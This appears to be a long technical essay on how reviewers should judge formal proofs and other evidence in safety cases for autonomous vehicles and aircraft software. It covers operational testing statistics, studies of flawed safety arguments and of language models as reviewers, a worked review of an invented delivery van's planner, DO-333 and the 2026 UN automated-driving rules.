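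Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least as safe, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Now suppose that an assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10 per cent belongs to cars only just more dangerous than human drivers. The odds in favour are then 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. Driving *n* miles without a fatality multiplies the odds by e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*), where *p* is the human rate and *ε* is a hundredth of it:

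e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*) = 19/9, so *n* ≈ 69 million miles.

If the assessor starts with 10 per cent confidence, the odds must grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles of driving. Evidence that raised the initial confidence from 10 to 90 per cent would save about 400 million of those miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple, verified safety subsystem could provide some of that evidence. But the confidence must be in the whole car, so a proof about the braking software cannot supply 90 per cent unless the other steps in the argument are equally well supported. If the assessor's only belief is about the hundredfold goal, no amount of driving will justify claiming that the car is better than that.

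Software updates reduce this saving. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. Zhao and colleagues give some credit for tests of earlier versions. After 69 million failure-free miles, a car maker certain that its update is at least as safe as the previous version needs no further driving. One that is 99 per cent sure needs another 19 million miles, and one that is 80 per cent sure needs another 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) similarly examines how far failure-free driving in autumn and winter supports a claim about spring and summer.

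*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even a conservative calculation can be dangerously optimistic when failure records lack detail. Suppose a monitor can fail either by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly, and its log records two failures but not which kind. A worst-case calculation that treats them simply as two failures can give too much confidence in the monitor. The remedy is to repeat the calculation for two misses, two false alarms and one of each, and use the lowest confidence that results. In one of the paper's examples, that confidence was zero, however many successes followed the failures.

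They also tested the assumption that each result is independent of the last. If an assessor doubts this assumption, a very long run without failures eventually lowers the worst-case confidence, because the car may have met only a long stretch of easy conditions. The method's guarantee is a theorem with assumptions, and anyone who cites it in a safety case has to justify them, as with any other proof.

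## Why formal claims persuade, and what changes when the argument itself is formalised

An assessor who decides that a proof leaves a 1 per cent doubt is making a judgement, and the presence of mathematics may influence it. After reading SRI's papers, several specialists on the SIFT panel believed that SRI had proved more than it had. Researchers have measured how mathematics affects general readers, and how often reviewers of real safety cases miss a weak step. Some want to write the safety argument itself in logic so that a computer can check it.

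### The nonsense math effect

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 American adults to judge the quality of two pieces of research from their abstracts. All had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and most had read at least ten research reports. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other about how a criminal record affects job applicants. Both came from well-cited papers in good journals. Each participant saw one of the two with an extra sentence at the end, which announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects":

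*T*_PP = *T*₀ − *f* *T*₀ *d*_f² − *f* *T*_P *d*_f.

Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. Participants rated each abstract from 0 to 100, and Eriksson calculated how much higher they rated the one with the equation.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the equation |
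|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

The overall effect is small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of 21 points. For the technical group, the results are compatible with anything from a 6-point penalty to a 3-point advantage. The 16 medical graduates are too few to support any conclusion. Eriksson acknowledges that something other than mathematical training may explain the difference between the groups. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. A 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, which Eriksson cites, similarly found that irrelevant neuroscience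 made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts, but not to neuroscientists.

Most safety engineers belong to the group that the equation did not impress, and they have far longer to read a safety case than Eriksson's participants had for an abstract. But Eriksson used a nonsense equation, whereas the theorem in a safety case is usually true and concerns a real part of the system. The reader has to notice that the theorem supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it, a harder task that Eriksson did not test. The neuroscience result also suggests that people need expertise in the particular subject. A brake engineer may know little about model checking, and managers who rely on the safety case may know less.

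Specialists can misjudge a document too. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) asked an audience of certification experts, "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?" This is only an anecdote, but Bloomfield has worked on safety cases for decades.

### Flaws in real safety arguments

For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. One supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe. Another argued that a layer of Swiss clay could hold radioactive waste safely for ten million years. The third was a preliminary study of a single safety case for all of European airspace. Two reviewers read each case independently and then agreed on which of their objections were justified.

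| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The most common flaw was a reason that did not support its claim. In the vertical-distance case, the claim that there is direct evidence for the validity of the flight crews' training rests on four premises, but three of them are only claims that somebody has specified parts of the training. In the airspace study, neither of the two arguments covered what might go wrong when one region's controller hands an aircraft over to the next.

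The reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 flaws. Part of the disagreement is trivial, because reviewer A stopped marking one faulty inference after a few repetitions, while reviewer B marked every instance. If that inference counts as one flaw, they agreed on 5 of 31.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed, by the method ecologists use to count fish from two catches. B found 5 of A's 24 flaws, or about a fifth, and 12 flaws altogether. If B found about a fifth of all the flaws there were, the total is

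24 × 12 / 5 ≈ 58,

so the two reviewers together found about half. The estimate assumes that they worked independently and that every flaw was equally easy to see. If some flaws were easier than others, both reviewers would tend to find the same ones, and the true total would be higher. Neither reviewer was an expert on air traffic or nuclear waste, so specialists might have done better.

Greenwell and colleagues drew on these cases and five general lists of fallacies to compile 33 fallacies to look for in safety arguments. Several describe common misuses of proof. "Oversimplification" means citing results from a model without showing that the model matches the system. "Fallacious composition" means concluding that a system has a property because its parts do, without considering how they interact. A proof of pointwise robustness would be an "irrelevant premise" if it were used to support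 a claim about a whole car, and Bloomfield and colleagues reject that use. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to test whether the list makes reviewers more accurate.

Reviewers also disagree about how good a given objection is. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed two reviewers' ratings of 172 objections to two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. The reviewers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When judging whether the cruise-control objections gave a good reason, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75, about what chance would produce.

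Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to rate the objections and reported that it agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other. But they tested it mainly on objections that the reviewers had rated differently, where almost any third opinion would produce the same result. When rating the reasons given in the cruise-control objections, the program gave 40 of 42 the top rating, so it barely distinguished between them.

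### Language models as reviewers

GPT-4, a language model from 2023, wrote those objections. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports that about 52 per cent of them stated concretely what was wrong, where and why, and about 5 per cent were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the method on safety cases and adopted about 32 per cent of the model's objections. Only the model found about 30 per cent of the objections in that study, and only people found about 23 per cent.

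Viger argues that this is a fairly safe use of a language model, because a mistaken objection creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is right as long as engineers keep looking for problems themselves. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, worry that automation will tempt engineers to take short cuts in their own thinking. They surveyed 14 works on language models and safety arguments and concluded that none had demonstrated a benefit. The examples in those works were small and came from academic papers, so the models might have seen them in training. Graydon and Lehman also suggest that researchers compare the models with the cheaper alternative of giving engineers a checklist of common objections.

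A language model's mistakes matter more if engineers use the model to approve an argument. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 and early 2025 review four assurance cases, producing 960 reviews. One model correctly flagged that a drug pump's safety case did not support its claim that the pump prevents overdoses. But reviews from all four models sometimes contained invented facts, such as parts of the argument that did not exist, and the models' ratings agreed about as often as they would by chance. Yu and colleagues could not calculate error rates because there is no public set of safety cases with known flaws.

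Related tasks provide some error rates. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) tested a model on argument diagrams with three to ten boxes. The model found nearly all the planted defects but objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams, and for about 6 per cent its verdict changed when the researchers repeated the same request. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for computer hardware, where models rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. It also found that tests with artificial bugs hid some of the models' misses, so a near-perfect score on planted defects may overstate how many real defects a model finds.

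The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found only 60 per cent of the mistakes planted in scientific papers, but human researchers confirmed 83 per cent of the mistakes it reported in published papers. More recent systems raise fewer false alarms. For most of the systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), fewer than one in ten objections to papers without planted errors were clearly false.

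Even a modest rate of false objections from such a reviewer can lead engineers to dismiss correct ones. Suppose a safety case has 300 steps, 6 of them flawed, and a model catches all 6 but also objects to a tenth of the sound steps. The engineers receive about 35 objections, of which 29 are mistaken. They can check that many, but if they get used to dismissing objections, they may dismiss the 6 correct ones. The error rates may also differ for overstated proofs, because a missing box or a wrong figure is easier to define than a true theorem cited for too strong a claim.

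### Writing the argument in logic

A safety argument can have a formal pedigree of its own if its authors write the claims as logical formulas. A proof checker can then test whether the top claim follows from the premises. Here is a short invented argument about a car:

1. obstacle in the lane → camera software reports it
2. camera software reports it → car brakes in time
3. car brakes in time → no collision

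Conclusion: obstacle in the lane → no collision.

If the author forgets the second premise, the checker rejects the argument, and a suitable tool can show why with a case where the software reports an obstacle and the car fails to brake. With all three premises, the checker accepts the argument, correctly, because the conclusion follows from them. But if the camera software misses pedestrians at night, the first premise is false, and the car may hit one. The formulas contain no information about how well the camera works. The checker doesn't use the meaning of "camera software reports it", so it would accept the same argument if the phrase meant that the car radio was on.

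In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon gives an example in which every premise looks true. Banks are next to rivers, and the Desert Bank is a bank, so a logic program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings, but the same error can be harder to notice with the word "verified". Suppose one premise is that verified software is fit for the road, where "verified" means that it has passed proofs, tests and trials. Another premise is that the braking controller is verified, where "verified" means that a model checker found no fault in the controller's model. If the author uses one symbol for both meanings, a machine can "prove" that the controller is fit for the road.

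An author can also turn a weak inference into a premise. Graydon gives the example of a rule that a program meets its deadlines if engineers have reviewed the code and it has passed its unit tests, which test small pieces separately. Neither activity shows this, but the checker will apply the rule once somebody has entered it. However, writing the rule down gives a human reviewer a specific sentence to challenge.

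### Rushby's proposal and Graydon's survey

In papers from 2010 and 2013, which Graydon summarises, John Rushby made the best-known case for formalising safety arguments. Rushby separates doubt about whether the conclusion follows from doubt about whether the evidence is good enough. A computer can largely remove the first kind of doubt, so experts can concentrate on the second. Rushby accepts that some parts of a safety case cannot become logical deductions. These include probabilities, expert judgements and the claim that engineers have dealt with every hazard, since nobody can be sure the list of hazards is complete.

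Rushby expected formalising the argument to help partly because theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own formal proofs. If a specialist makes such errors in mathematics, people who write safety arguments hundreds of pages long may well make them too. An assessor could also remove an assumption from a formal version and quickly find out what depends on it by checking whether the proof still works. But Rushby acknowledged that the value of formalising depends on how often real safety arguments contain logical errors, and he called for experiments to find out.

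Graydon examined 20 papers that proposed formalising safety arguments or similar ones, the most recent from 2014. Six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify greater confidence in the conclusion, but none offered substantial evidence. Only one paper tried to show that there was a problem to solve, citing the flaws that Greenwell and colleagues had found. Graydon found that none of the seven kinds of flaw in that study was strictly formal, meaning detectable from the argument's form alone. A proof checker cannot establish from the form that specifying a training course is different from validating it, or that aircraft cross from one region to another.

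This is good evidence that informal flaws are the larger problem, but three safety cases are a small sample. Although none of the 31 distinct flaws was a formal error, the true share of formal errors could still be up to about one in ten. The reviewers may also have overlooked some formal errors, since they seem to have missed many flaws of other kinds.

Formalising an argument also has drawbacks. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors use safety cases, and many of them cannot read symbolic logic. Graydon points out that the system could become less safe if this leads them to make more mistakes than the checker prevents. Eriksson's experiment suggests that readers who cannot follow the formulas may also trust the argument more because of them. One solution would be to keep the ordinary-language version alongside the formal one, but then somebody has to check that the two still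 match after every change.

Graydon proposed experiments to measure these effects. Researchers could plant logical errors in a safety argument and count how many of the errors human reviewers miss, or compare how well engineers and managers understand formal and informal versions of the same argument. They could also measure how long formalisation takes and test whether it helps assessors agree on whether the evidence is sufficient.

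Since then, language models have made it easier to produce formal versions. Graydon and Lehman's survey includes four works that use language models this way. Rohlinger and colleagues describe one system in which a language model extracts statements from the text of a safety case and a logic program analyses them. The logic program's answer depends on accurate extraction, just as Amazon's policy checks depend on accurate translation.

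The 2026 study of argument diagrams compared the language model with an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. By design, the program accepts every correctly structured diagram, catches every defect of the types it covers and always gives the same answer for the same diagram. It was about a thousand times faster than the language model. For errors of structure, a conventional checker is clearly better than a language model. But Graydon asked how many such errors human reviewers miss, and whether managers and engineers still understand the argument after somebody has turned it into logic. Those questions still seem to lack an experimental answer.

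## How to review a formal claim in a safety case

A formal claim often reaches a reviewer as a single sentence. Take an invented one from the maker of a small driverless delivery van: "The planner is built on automata theory and formally verified, so the vehicle cannot cause a collision." The planner is the software that decides how the van moves. Behind such a sentence there may be a year of careful proof or almost nothing, and a reviewer can find out which in ten steps:

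1. Get the exact theorem.
2. Decide whether it concerns a general theory, a model or the code.
3. Check that the proof is complete.
4. List every assumption, with its evidence and its owner.
5. Trace the property to a named hazard.
6. Match the proved version and settings to the delivered ones.
7. List what lies outside the proof.
8. Test hardest where the assumptions could fail.
9. Check that somebody monitors the assumptions in service and that changes trigger a new proof.
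10. Rewrite the claim so that it says no more than the theorem and the other evidence support.

The order of the ten steps saves work, since there is no point in testing the assumptions of an unfinished proof. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that Goal Structuring Notation, which is commonly used to diagram safety cases, shows the structure of an argument but gives limited guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) examines how well the evidence supports each claim, and the ten steps do the same for formal proofs.

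### The theorem and its proof

Nobody can check the word "verified", so the reviewer asks for the theorem itself, with a definition of every term. A certificate or the name of a well-known tool is a bad answer. The van's maker gives a good one:

for every tick *t*, listed(*t*) ⇒ not enter(*t*).

The planner runs once per 0.1-second tick. "Enter" means that the planner tells the waiting van to start crossing a junction. "Listed" means that the planner's list of nearby road users includes one predicted to reach the van's path within 6 seconds. The formal claim does not contain the word "collision".

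Next, the reviewer needs to know what the theorem is about. The reviewer can cross out "built on automata theory" because it refers to a general theory. The phrase was equally true of the driverless vehicle Alice, whose early state machine failed its checks. "Formally verified" turns out to mean that a model checker searched an automaton from which another tool generates the planner's C code, so the theorem is about a model. The maker has also run 2,000 test sequences through both the automaton and the program without finding a difference. This is useful evidence that they match, but it isn't a proof. A bad answer would be that the proof "covers the software", without anything to connect the proof to the software.

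The check for completeness is the one that would have most helped the VIPER chip's customers. Many model checkers have a quick mode that only searches runs up to a chosen length. The van maker's summary reports "no violation found", but the tool's log shows that the search stopped after 50 ticks, or 5 seconds of driving. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, a user can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on, and later theorems may then depend on the missing part. A good answer is a set of files with which the reviewer can rerun the whole proof, and a log free of length limits, placeholders and time-outs. The van's maker repeats the search without the limit, and it finishes without finding a counterexample.

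### Assumptions and the hazard

Some assumptions come from the proof. The van's model assumes that the planner runs on time. It also allows for at most eight road users, because the engineers had to keep the number of states manageable. The reviewer will find other assumptions only by asking which hazard the property is supposed to prevent.

Here the hazard is that the van pulls out in front of crossing traffic. To get clear of the junction, it has to travel 12 metres from a standstill. With an acceleration of 1 m/s², that takes

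√(2 × 12 / 1) ≈ 4.9 seconds,

so if nobody will arrive within 6 seconds, the van is out of the way in time. The sensors, however, must report a crossing car 6 seconds before it arrives. They reach 60 metres, which is far enough only for cars travelling at up to 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. The full list now looks like this:

| Assumption | Evidence offered | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The planner runs every 0.1 seconds | Timing measurements on the van's computer | Platform team |
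| No more than eight road users are on the list | None | Nobody |
| The list includes everyone who will reach the van's path within 6 seconds | Daylight trials with cars | Perception team |
| No crossing vehicle exceeds 36 km/h | A speed limit of 30 km/h | Nobody |
| The van clears the junction within 6 seconds | Calculation for 1 m/s² | Motor team |

If an assumption has no owner, it can become false without anybody noticing. The speed limit is also poor evidence of traffic speed, because drivers may exceed it. The maker measures traffic speeds along the van's routes and drops two junctions where some cars are too fast. It deals with the limit of eight road users more neatly, by changing the planner so that the van waits whenever the list is longer. This removes the assumption but requires a new proof.

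An answer to the question about hazards is bad if it only sounds relevant. For example, Katz and colleagues' third property of the ACAS Xu networks could hold even if every encounter it covers ended in a near-collision. Definitions can cause the same problem. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), experts finishing the UN's rules on automated driving considered a proposal to count animals as "other road users". Some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. The draft rules already listed animal behaviour among the things a system may have to handle, and the experts postponed the question. Whether the theorem applies to the van when a dog is crossing depends on whether animals count as road users.

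### The van that customers receive

The maker proved its theorem for release 4.2 of the planner, but the vans on sale run release 4.3. A new setting in that release shortens the prediction from 6 seconds to 4 so that vans wait less at busy junctions. The proof still succeeds when the maker reruns the model checker, but "listed" now means "predicted to arrive within 4 seconds", and the van still takes 4.9 seconds to get clear. Because a new release can leave the formula true but no longer strong enough to rule out the hazard, the reviewer has to recheck the link between the formula and the hazard as well as the proof.

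A good answer to the question about versions is a digital fingerprint of the code and settings that is stored with the proof and compared automatically at each release. The public list of verified configurations for seL4 is also a good example. "The changes were minor" is a bad answer. The van's maker restores the 6-second setting and repeats the proof for release 4.3.1.

The reviewer then writes down what the proof leaves out. For the van, that includes the sensors, the steering, the brakes, the compiler and every manoeuvre other than setting off across a junction. It also includes a cyclist who swerves into the van's path after it has started. If the maker says that nothing important is missing, the reviewer should look at the supporting software first, as the lean-zip case suggests.

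A proof about a vehicle's planner does not cover faults in the software that gives the planner its list of objects. For *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial analysis tool on the source code of YOLO, a widely used program that recognises objects in images. The tool reported memory leaks and many places where the program releases memory without checking that this is valid, which might load incorrect but plausible numbers into the network. It also found that a demonstration feature could read an image while another part of the program was changing it. A vehicle that used this feature might miss an object, and its planner would then receive an incorrect list.

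### Tests, monitoring and the claim that survives

The reviewer would learn little from another thousand tests of the planner's logic, because the model checker has already covered it. Tests are more useful where an assumption might fail. On a steep ramp, the fully loaded van accelerates at only 0.6 m/s² and needs 6.3 seconds to get clear, so the maker sets a load limit and removes the ramp from the routes. The daylight trials had used only cars, so the maker repeats them with cyclists, who are harder to detect. The sensors detect all 300 cars in time, but only 296 of 300 cyclists. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of late or missed detections of cyclists could be as high as 3 per cent.

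Assumptions that hold at launch may fail a year later. The van can record how long each crossing takes and every case in which a road user first appears on the list with less than 6 seconds to go. Each late appearance shows that an assumption has failed, usually without an accident, so a plan to investigate only after a collision is inadequate. People the sensors never detect will not appear in this record, so somebody also has to review samples of the video. ModelPlex can generate some monitors of this kind from the proof.

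The maker also needs a written list of changes, including new code, settings, sensors, loads and routes, that require a new proof or a new check of the assumptions. The Remote Agent's deadlock came from code that programmers wrote after model checking ended.

After all this, the reviewer can rewrite the original sentence:

> Model checking proved that, in the design model of planner 4.3.1, the van never starts to cross a junction while its list includes a road user predicted to reach its path within 6 seconds. This reduces the risk of pulling out in front of crossing traffic on the approved routes, in daylight and within the load limit. In trials, the sensors listed all 300 cars and 296 of 300 cyclists in time. The proof does not cover the sensors, the compiled program or any other manoeuvre.

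The revised claim omits automata theory and the word "cannot". It is much less impressive, but a regulator can check every part of it, and the figure for cyclists shows where the maker should spend money next. An assessor who needs a failure rate can estimate the doubt about each part and add up the estimates.

### How Airbus replaced tests with proofs

Civil aviation already requires several of these steps. Regulators judge airborne software largely by DO-178C, a standard that sets more objectives for software whose failure would be more dangerous. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (DO-333, 2011), still the current edition, describes how a proof can meet some of those objectives. It lets developers use formal methods for a few objectives or as the main evidence for many.

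AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* explains that an analysis counts as formal under DO-333 only if it is sound. AbsInt sells analysis tools, but this requirement is in DO-333 itself. Developers must also describe and justify every assumption behind each analysis. Under these rules, a company that used a model checker to check only the first 50 ticks of each run could not claim to have proved a property of all runs.

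When a proof replaces unit tests, four additional objectives apply, according to Military Embedded Systems. Developers have to show that they have verified each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, that there are no unintended data flows, and that there is no extra code. These objectives apply because a proof that starts from the requirements could miss code that no requirement asks for. Engineers can find such code during testing by measuring which parts of the program the tests have run.

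Suppose that a small function limits a rudder command to 30 degrees either way, and its only requirement is

for every input *x*, −30 ≤ limit(*x*) ≤ 30.

A function that always returns zero satisfies this requirement but would leave the pilot without rudder control. The developer needs a second requirement, that limit(*x*) = *x* whenever *x* is within the range. Checking the requirements for completeness should reveal the omission.

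*Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) reports that Airbus used formal methods for certification credit on the A380, before the supplement (DO-333) existed, but that persuading the authorities was apparently "not a trivial matter". The standard at the time mentioned formal methods only as an alternative and gave little guidance on using them. For part of the software, Airbus engineers wrote a contract for each small function, stating what must be true before it runs and what it must then achieve. They used a tool called Caveat to help prove that the C code met each contract, and these proofs replaced unit tests. Airbus also used sound analysis to calculate upper limits on running time and on the use of the stack, a part of working memory that a program can exhaust. According to AbsInt, DO-333 lists both analyses as reference applications.

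Hervé Delseny, an Airbus engineer, then helped write the new guidance. Brown, Delseny and colleagues write that the subgroup aimed to make formal methods a recognised approach to certification. Military Embedded Systems cites experience at Airbus and Dassault Aviation as evidence that formal verification and reviews together can meet the four additional objectives.

Even so, the credit is limited. Caveat analyses C code, so developers need separate evidence about the compiler. Nine years later, FAS's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) was still giving guidance on claiming credit for the machine code. Developers also still have to run tests on the real computer. And the proofs concern requirements that somebody else has derived from the aircraft's needs. DO-333 offers no protection if those requirements are wrong, as they were in the A320 that ran off the runway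 at Warsaw.

NASA expected developers to need more help than the supplement gave, so in 2012 it commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce worked examples for developers and certification authorities. NASA Langley's *DO-333 Case Studies* presents these examples.

### Neural networks under aviation rules

DO-333 suits software whose requirements engineers can write down function by function. Khlaaf and Ryan explain that a trained network is different because its design determines how it learns, but not what it learns. Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that some vision networks may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety. They are more hopeful about planning, for which engineers can at least formulate properties. The van's maker was therefore right to start with the planner, although vision, the harder part, remains unproved.

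The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning guidance in 2024. EASA asks developers to define the operating conditions, manage the training data, and verify the trained network both before and after converting it for the aircraft's computer. The second check corresponds to the reviewer's question about the delivered version. EASA accepts formal methods as one possible source of evidence. In 2023 it published a study with Collins Aerospace of a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. A natural property for such a network is that signs of greater wear should never increase the estimate, which is easy to state in symbols and matters for reasons an engineer can see immediately.

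### Car standards without an exchange rate

MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes that ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in cars' electronics and software, requires a safety case argument. The standard recommends but does not require formal verification of software units at the two highest of its four integrity levels. It also covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. If the van's planner correctly follows a rule that allows too little time, the design is dangerous even though nothing has malfunctioned.

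A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with such shortcomings, but *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers the two standards together insufficient for self-driving cars. It recommends adding UL 4600, which calls for a safety case covering the vehicle, its infrastructure and the company's processes. UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case has stopped being true. The van's record of late appearances would be one such indicator.

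DO-333 lists what a proof must show before it can replace particular tests. Neither ISO 26262 nor UL 4600 has an equivalent, so a car maker can put a proof into its safety case, but the assessor decides how much it counts.

### The UN rules at the end of 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved identical rules for automated driving in two votes on 24 June 2026, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports. One vote was under a 1958 agreement, whose members accept each other's approvals, and the other was under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. The version under the 1998 agreement is a template, and each country decides whether to adopt it, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

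The binding version, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the 62 members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. The members who voted in June were unanimous, so the regulation will probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

Its requirements overlap with the ten steps. A manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, provide the safety case and monitor its vehicles in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the January draft of the template, adds that internal and external auditors would periodically examine the manufacturer's safety management system. The authorities would assess the safety case itself and could demand demonstrations or further tests. An audit of the management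 system might confirm that the company has a procedure for rerunning proofs, but somebody assessing the safety case would have to notice that the van's 6 seconds had become 4.

It is uncertain whether assessors can do this. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the car industry in the United States, supported adopting the template but told the US regulator that no jurisdiction had the technical capacity for such detailed assessments. It also objected that the draft did not state what qualifications auditors and independent reviewers need, or whether an independent reviewer may work for the manufacturer. The industry has an interest in lighter review and was arguing against approval before sale, which US law does not require, but its point about expertise is serious. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the other participating countries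 without further checks, so one assessor who misreads a theorem could admit the car to dozens of markets.

The draft also required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", wording very like the van maker's. The Alliance called this unachievable, given hidden objects, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping. A manufacturer might respond to the requirement with a theorem like that of RSS, and an assessor should then ask whether "cause" means the same thing in the requirement and the theorem.

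GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance and interpretation document for official consideration in March 2027, and final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029. Advice on assessing formal evidence would fit well in either.

### Does such a review ask more of proofs than of tests?

An engineer who has spent a year on a proof may find the ten steps unfair, because test reports also depend on assumptions and reviewers often accept them after far fewer questions. Most of the steps apply to tests with little change. A reviewer can ask which version the testers used, whether their conditions resembled real roads, how they recognised a failure and which hazard the test addressed. Reviewers who ask these questions only about proofs should ask them about all other evidence too.

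A June 2026 proposal to amend the UN rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Bloomfield and colleagues also want developers to justify any change they make to a system to get it to run in a simulator.

One good reason to question a proof more closely than a set of trials is that people draw stronger conclusions from it. Few readers would infer from 300 successful trials that a van cannot crash, but the word "proved" can lead them to think so. If the van's maker had claimed only the property it proved, the reviewer would have had much less to do.

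The second objection is that companies will avoid formal methods if using them brings so much scrutiny. The burden is real, especially for a small company, and the Alliance fears that a shortage of qualified reviewers will delay new vehicles. But Airbus had difficulty when the rules didn't specify enough about what a proof had to show. A developer who knows the questions in advance can answer them while doing the proof, when most answers take little work. The engineers who built the van's model could have written down the limit of eight road users in a minute on the day they chose it.

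Reviewers can also decide how much effort to spend on a proof by first checking whether the safety case still supports its conclusion without it. If the tests and other evidence are enough, the proof is extra support and needs only a brief look. If they are not, reviewers should apply all ten steps to the proof, and the developer should get credit for the tests it replaces.
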